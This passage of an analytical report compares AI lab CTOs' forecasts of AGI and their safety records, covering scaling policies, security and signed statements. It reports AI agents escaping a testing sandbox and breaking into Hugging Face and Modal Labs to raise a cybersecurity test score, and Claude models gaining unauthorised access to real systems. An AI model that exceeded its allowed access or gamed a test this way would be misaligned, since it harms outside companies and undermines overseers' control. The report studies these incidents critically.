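The accuracy of her forecast depends on what "PhD-level" means. If it means answering hard questions in one's own subject, the forecast came true within three months. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI also recruited experts with doctorates for comparison, and they scored about 70%.

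People earn doctorates for original research, however, and exam questions are a poor substitute for it. By this stricter standard, the forecast came true about when she said it would, or slightly later. Brockman told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that a physicist had recently given OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and received a solution 12 hours later. This is a company president's anecdote about his own product, but the Riemann proof later that year went far beyond what anyone expects of a doctoral student.

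Murati's forecast was right, and possibly too cautious. But it was easy to meet, because she never listed the "specific tasks" and a single success in any field would have been enough. It also wasn't about AGI, so its success is no evidence that OpenAI's AGI forecasts are reliable.

### Whether the forecasts can be compared

The definitions of AGI differ so much that putting these forecasts on one timeline would be misleading. Brockman alone has used several. Averaging his "couple of years" with Hassabis's "five to ten" would give a number that neither man believes and that fits neither's description of AGI. Comparing forecasts of particular achievements, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, makes more sense because people can agree on whether an achievement has happened. But these forecasts don't directly predict AGI, because a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail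 at some untested office task.

Commercial interest is a more serious problem. OpenAI needs investors and customers to believe that much better models are coming, and Brockman spoke to Stratechery to promote Astra. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025) describes Hassabis as quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons, although he has a business too. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also once gave the word AGI contractual consequences, but Stratechery's interviewer thought that AGI was out of the agreement by September 2026, so Brockman was probably freer to use the word than before.

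The CTOs have a stake in their forecasts, but they can still be right, and they see models before anyone else does. It is probably best to give more weight to remarks that don't help the speaker. Kavukcuoglu said there was no recipe for AGI just after releasing a very successful model, when he could easily have boasted. For the same reason, Brockman's admission that AI still failed at basic tasks deserves more trust than his "extremely clear" remark.

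The speakers also made their forecasts at different times, so comparing them requires converting them to calendar years. When Brockman reportedly said "two or three years" in 2017, he meant 2019 or 2020, while his "couple of years" in April 2026 meant 2028. Over those nine years, his estimate of how far away AGI was hardly changed. A sceptic could fairly say that AGI is always two years away, although the systems of 2026 can do much more than those of 2017. By September, Brockman had stopped saying two years and was talking about the current model instead.

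The table lists the main statements in order, with the post each speaker held at the time. An empty cell means the statement did not include that part of a forecast.

| When | Speaker and post | Definition or achievement | Date or range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brockman, CTO of OpenAI (as Collison recalls) | | Two or three years, so 2019–2020 | |
| 2018 | Brockman, CTO of OpenAI | | "Near-term" | Could not rule it out |
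| April 2023 | Murati, CTO of OpenAI | Highly autonomous systems with significant economic output across domains | | "Far" from a safe, reliable and aligned one |
| June 2024 | Murati, CTO of OpenAI | PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks (not AGI) | About a year and a half, so December 2025 | |
| Mid-2025 | Brockman, president of OpenAI | A Millennium Prize problem (not AGI) | Two to five years, so 2027–2030 | "No question" that it would happen |
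| Around the end of 2025 | Kavukcuoglu, CTO of Google DeepMind | | | No recipe yet |
| April 2026 | Brockman, president of OpenAI | Almost any intellectual task on a computer, with uneven ability | A couple of years, so by about April 2028 | "Extremely clear" |
| September 2026 | Brockman, president of OpenAI | Most people's threshold for AGI | The previous model, Astra or the next | "I think" |
| November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind | | | |

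## What they have said and done about safety

Evidence about how a CTO approaches safety comes in three forms, and some of it is worth much more than the rest.

- Stated views are easy to find and cheap to give. They can show which risks a person has thought about, but not what that person would give up to reduce them.
- A safety duty makes the holder answerable for part of the work. It is weak evidence of belief, since an executive can run a safety programme well without being very worried.
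- Decisions are the best evidence because they usually cost something, such as months of delay or engineers who could have been building products. Unfortunately, companies tend to announce them as "we", and outsiders seldom learn who made the choice or who argued against it.

### McCandlish and Anthropic's scaling policy

Sam McCandlish had the most clearly defined safety duty of the eight CTOs. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) identifies him as CTO and says he had also served as Responsible Scaling Officer "over the last year". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The announcement is much better evidence that McCandlish was CTO than the Wikipedia draft, and it means he held that post for at least 11 months before Patil replaced him.

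Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The measures become stricter as models reach set capability thresholds, such as the ability to do complex AI research on their own.

After the policy's first year, which McCandlish oversaw, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to other tests. It also admitted that some tests might have got slightly better results from the models with standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This last problem matters most, because Anthropic could miss a model crossing a threshold if its tests underestimate the model.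 Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still well short of the thresholds. Nobody outside the company had to agree with that judgment, though Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list of problems.

Combining the two jobs created a conflict of interest. McCandlish led pretraining, so he was presumably among the people most eager to start the next training run, and he also oversaw the policy that might forbid it. On the other hand, he knew the models well and wouldn't have had to persuade another department to stop training.

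When Anthropic separated the jobs, it said McCandlish would continue to focus on his work as CTO, and it advertised a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams involved. It did not mention a conflict. The simplest explanation is that the policy had become too much work for someone who already had a full-time job.

The change moved the policy out of engineering but still left it with someone involved in building models. Kaplan was the company's top scientist and had his own reasons to want better models. An officer from outside research and engineering would have been more independent, but might have understood the work less well. It is hard to tell what difference the new officer made, because Anthropic rewrote the policy at the same time to make it more flexible. The officer also has some power over the rules, because he and the chief executive propose changes,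 which the board then approves.

### Patil and security

When Rahul Patil became CTO a year later, he took charge of security. This again made the CTO responsible for part of the policy, since Anthropic had listed its security team among those that carry it out. The stricter standard Anthropic was preparing in 2024 required tighter internal access controls and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's monitoring, so most of the company's other safeguards depend on good security.

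Patil's duty is narrower than McCandlish's was. His engineers can protect a model that Anthropic should never have trained, but his job description does not give him the final say on whether to train it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Patil's job description includes security, but it would be premature to blame him because it is unclear whether his engineers or the company's researchers were responsible for the set-up.

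When Patil joined Anthropic, he praised its "conscientious approach to pushing the boundaries of what's possible" and said he could not think of a greater calling and responsibility. New executives often say such things, and he may well have meant it, but he named no risks or safeguards, so his statement gives little indication of his views on safety.

### Murati on regulation

Mira Murati spoke in favour of government involvement in AI early in her tenure. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, she told TIME's *The Leadership Brief* that OpenAI was a small group of people and needed "a ton more input", including from regulators and governments. She said it was "not too early" for policymakers to get involved when the interviewer raised the fear that they would slow innovation.

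Fortune (2023) presented this as a call for regulators to step in now and remarked that executives don't normally encourage regulation of their own industries. Her words were milder than that, since she wanted governments to take part but didn't propose a licence, a compulsory test or any other rule that would have constrained OpenAI. A sceptic would add that regulation can suit a market leader, because smaller rivals find it harder to afford. Still, she could have said it was too early to regulate, as many executives in her position would have.

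Her safety duty was broader than Patil's because she led research and product as well as safety. This gave her the same conflict of interest as McCandlish, plus the pressure to launch products.

It is harder to say which release decisions were hers. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, three months into her tenure, and OpenAI held it back until March 2023. Greg Brockman, then president, told Stratechery that "we did the six-month delay", where "we" could mean Murati, Altman, Brockman himself or all of them. He also said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model first so that its systems for serving users would be ready for GPT-4. The wait therefore had at least one practical benefit, so not all of it should be attributed to caution.

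### Brockman on human control

Brockman says he cared about AI safety before OpenAI existed. He told Stratechery that while he was at Stripe he ran a weekly reading group on the long-term future of AI. The subject was "more philosophy at the time", he said, and much of the reading was thought experiments posted online. He decided that the best thing he could do with his career was to make AI go slightly better than it would without him. He was recalling events from more than ten years earlier, in an interview to promote a new model, but the group would have had other members who could contradict him.

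By September 2026, as president, he was saying that human judgement, oversight and control had to last forever, and that OpenAI regarded this as a "core invariant". He also said the company thought carefully about whether to describe its models as people or as tools.

A story he told about OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives a better idea of what he means by control. About a month before a deadline, one of OpenAI's models had found some improvements to the design. The engineers could have spent the month working out what it had done, but they chose to use the time to find more improvements and read through the changes afterwards.

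Brockman defended this by saying that the team had designed the hardware so that they could verify it, so they knew the result was correct. He thought people could accept work they hadn't fully inspected if the guardrails were good enough and a human remained accountable. This seems reasonable for a chip, which engineers can check against a specification, but it is much less reassuring for AI systems themselves, because nobody has a complete specification of good behaviour.

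### Whether OpenAI took security seriously

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. The agents had then broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems and was using Astra to look for weaknesses in them. The interviewer said this was fine, but that before the incident "it doesn't feel like OpenAI was particularly concerned about cybersecurity", and asked why the company hadn't done it sooner.

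Brockman first replied that there had been a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running the agents. The interviewer said that nobody had tested it well enough. He pointed out that OpenAI had been talking about the dangers of cyber-capable models since February but had not used those models to check its own sandbox.

Brockman then argued that starting a couple of months sooner would have achieved much less, because earlier models were much worse at finding weaknesses. This is a fair point about searching a whole company for flaws, but a poor one about the sandbox. A model good enough to break out of a sandbox is presumably good enough to help find the hole first, and human security testers could have looked for it too.

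Brockman's best evidence was his final claim, that in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI had expected such models to arrive and had put some of its best engineers to work on the most secure sandbox they could build on cloud infrastructure. If that is true, some people at OpenAI took the problem seriously months before the incident became public. But Brockman did not say whether the agents that escaped had been running in that sandbox. Either the sandbox failed, or OpenAI ran a dangerous test somewhere less secure than it could have.

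Brockman conceded that defenders had lost time, and said OpenAI had learned from the episode and changed its culture. Moving a quarter of the production engineers was a real sacrifice, and is better evidence of change than anything he said about culture. But OpenAI made that decision as a company, apparently after the damage was done, and Brockman was no longer CTO. The pause in training that followed the incident is even harder to credit to him, because Axios's account of it came from Altman.

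Brockman said that some of the written instructions OpenAI gave its earlier models now made Astra perform worse, and he compared those instructions to training wheels. At the end of the interview, the interviewer asked whether giving AI systems fewer and fewer rules wouldn't eventually make them uncontrollable.

Brockman answered that safety, security and alignment were requirements alongside capability, and were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. He said OpenAI had "line of sight" to monitorability, the ability to see what a system is doing and catch it if it misbehaves. He had used the same phrase about AGI in April, and both times it meant that OpenAI thinks it knows how to reach the goal but has not reached it yet. Removing advice on how to do a task differs from removing limits on what a model may do. Brockman wanted to keep building firm controls but expected some of them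 to become a hindrance too, so he only partly answered the question.

### Open release

Brockman told Stratechery that it was very important not to lock up advanced capabilities in a few labs forever. He argued that attackers will get them eventually, so defenders should get them first and use the time in between, which OpenAI calls the Defender's Window. Restricting access too tightly wastes that time. The argument depends on OpenAI being able to tell defenders from attackers, and on defenders fixing what they find.

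This argument supports wide access to models but not publishing their weights. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The labs disagree about open weights. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was absent from an open letter supporting open-weight models that summer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded separately, warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks but adding that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Patil and McCandlish may not agree with every part of Amodei's position.

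Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, and Timothée Lacroix, its CTO from the start, presumably helped make that possible. It was Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, rather than Lacroix, who called the American debate about AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as quoted in International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Mensch wanted companies to concentrate on containing and monitoring their agents. Lacroix might agree with him.

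Soumith Chintala is best known for PyTorch, which is free for anyone to use and modify. That work shows that he supports open software, but not necessarily open weights. A model with open weights might help someone attack a computer network as soon as it is released, whereas PyTorch can't until somebody has used it to train a model.

### Who signed the extinction statement

The nearest thing to a common test is whether they signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that it confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

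Two of the eight are listed as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Murati signed as CTO of OpenAI. McCandlish is listed as a co-founder of Anthropic, so he may not have been CTO yet. The displayed names do not include Brockman, Patil, Kavukcuoglu, Lacroix, Zoph or Chintala. Srinivas Narayanan, who later became OpenAI's CTO of enterprise applications, signed as a vice-president of engineering.

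Brockman is a good example of why a missing signature proves little. He says he had cared about the subject since his time at Stripe, and Altman and several other OpenAI co-founders signed. He may have disliked the wording, missed the email or thought enough of his colleagues had already signed. Kavukcuoglu's absence is similar, since Demis Hassabis and many others at Google DeepMind signed.

An employer's attitude may also have affected who signed. Chintala worked at Meta in 2023, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that no Meta leaders had signed. Patil was not yet at an AI lab, so there was little reason for anyone to ask him to sign.

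A signature is also weak evidence of the signer's views on policy, because someone can agree that extinction is a serious risk and still conclude that the safest course is for their own lab to build AGI first.

In July 2026, a second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An unofficial copy of the list from the first day, by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories. None of the eight is among the 867 who gave their names, but some may be among the 267 who signed anonymously or the people who signed later.

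The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines did sign by name, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. Eight people are far too few to show that scientists worry more than technology chiefs, and McCandlish had signed the stronger statement in 2023. The Decoder also noted that the signatories disagreed with each other. For example, John Schulman, Murati's chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, though he was speaking for himself.

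### Comparing the holders

Only Murati and McCandlish are known to have both publicly warned about extinction and had a formal safety duty. Brockman has explained his views at much greater length, but mostly since he stopped being CTO. The table covers the four CTOs about whom more is known than whether they signed such a warning.

| Holder | Stated view | Safety duty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
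| Brockman | Humans must keep control of AI forever (2026, as president) | Unclear | A quarter of production engineers moved to security (2026, as president, with others) |
| Murati | Regulators should get involved; extinction risk should be a global priority (2023, as CTO) | Led safety along with research and product | GPT-4 held back for six months during her tenure; her part is unclear |
| McCandlish | Extinction risk should be a global priority (2023, possibly before he was CTO) | Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024 | Oversaw the first year of the scaling policy |
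| Patil | General praise for Anthropic's conscientiousness (2025, as CTO) | Security | Unclear |
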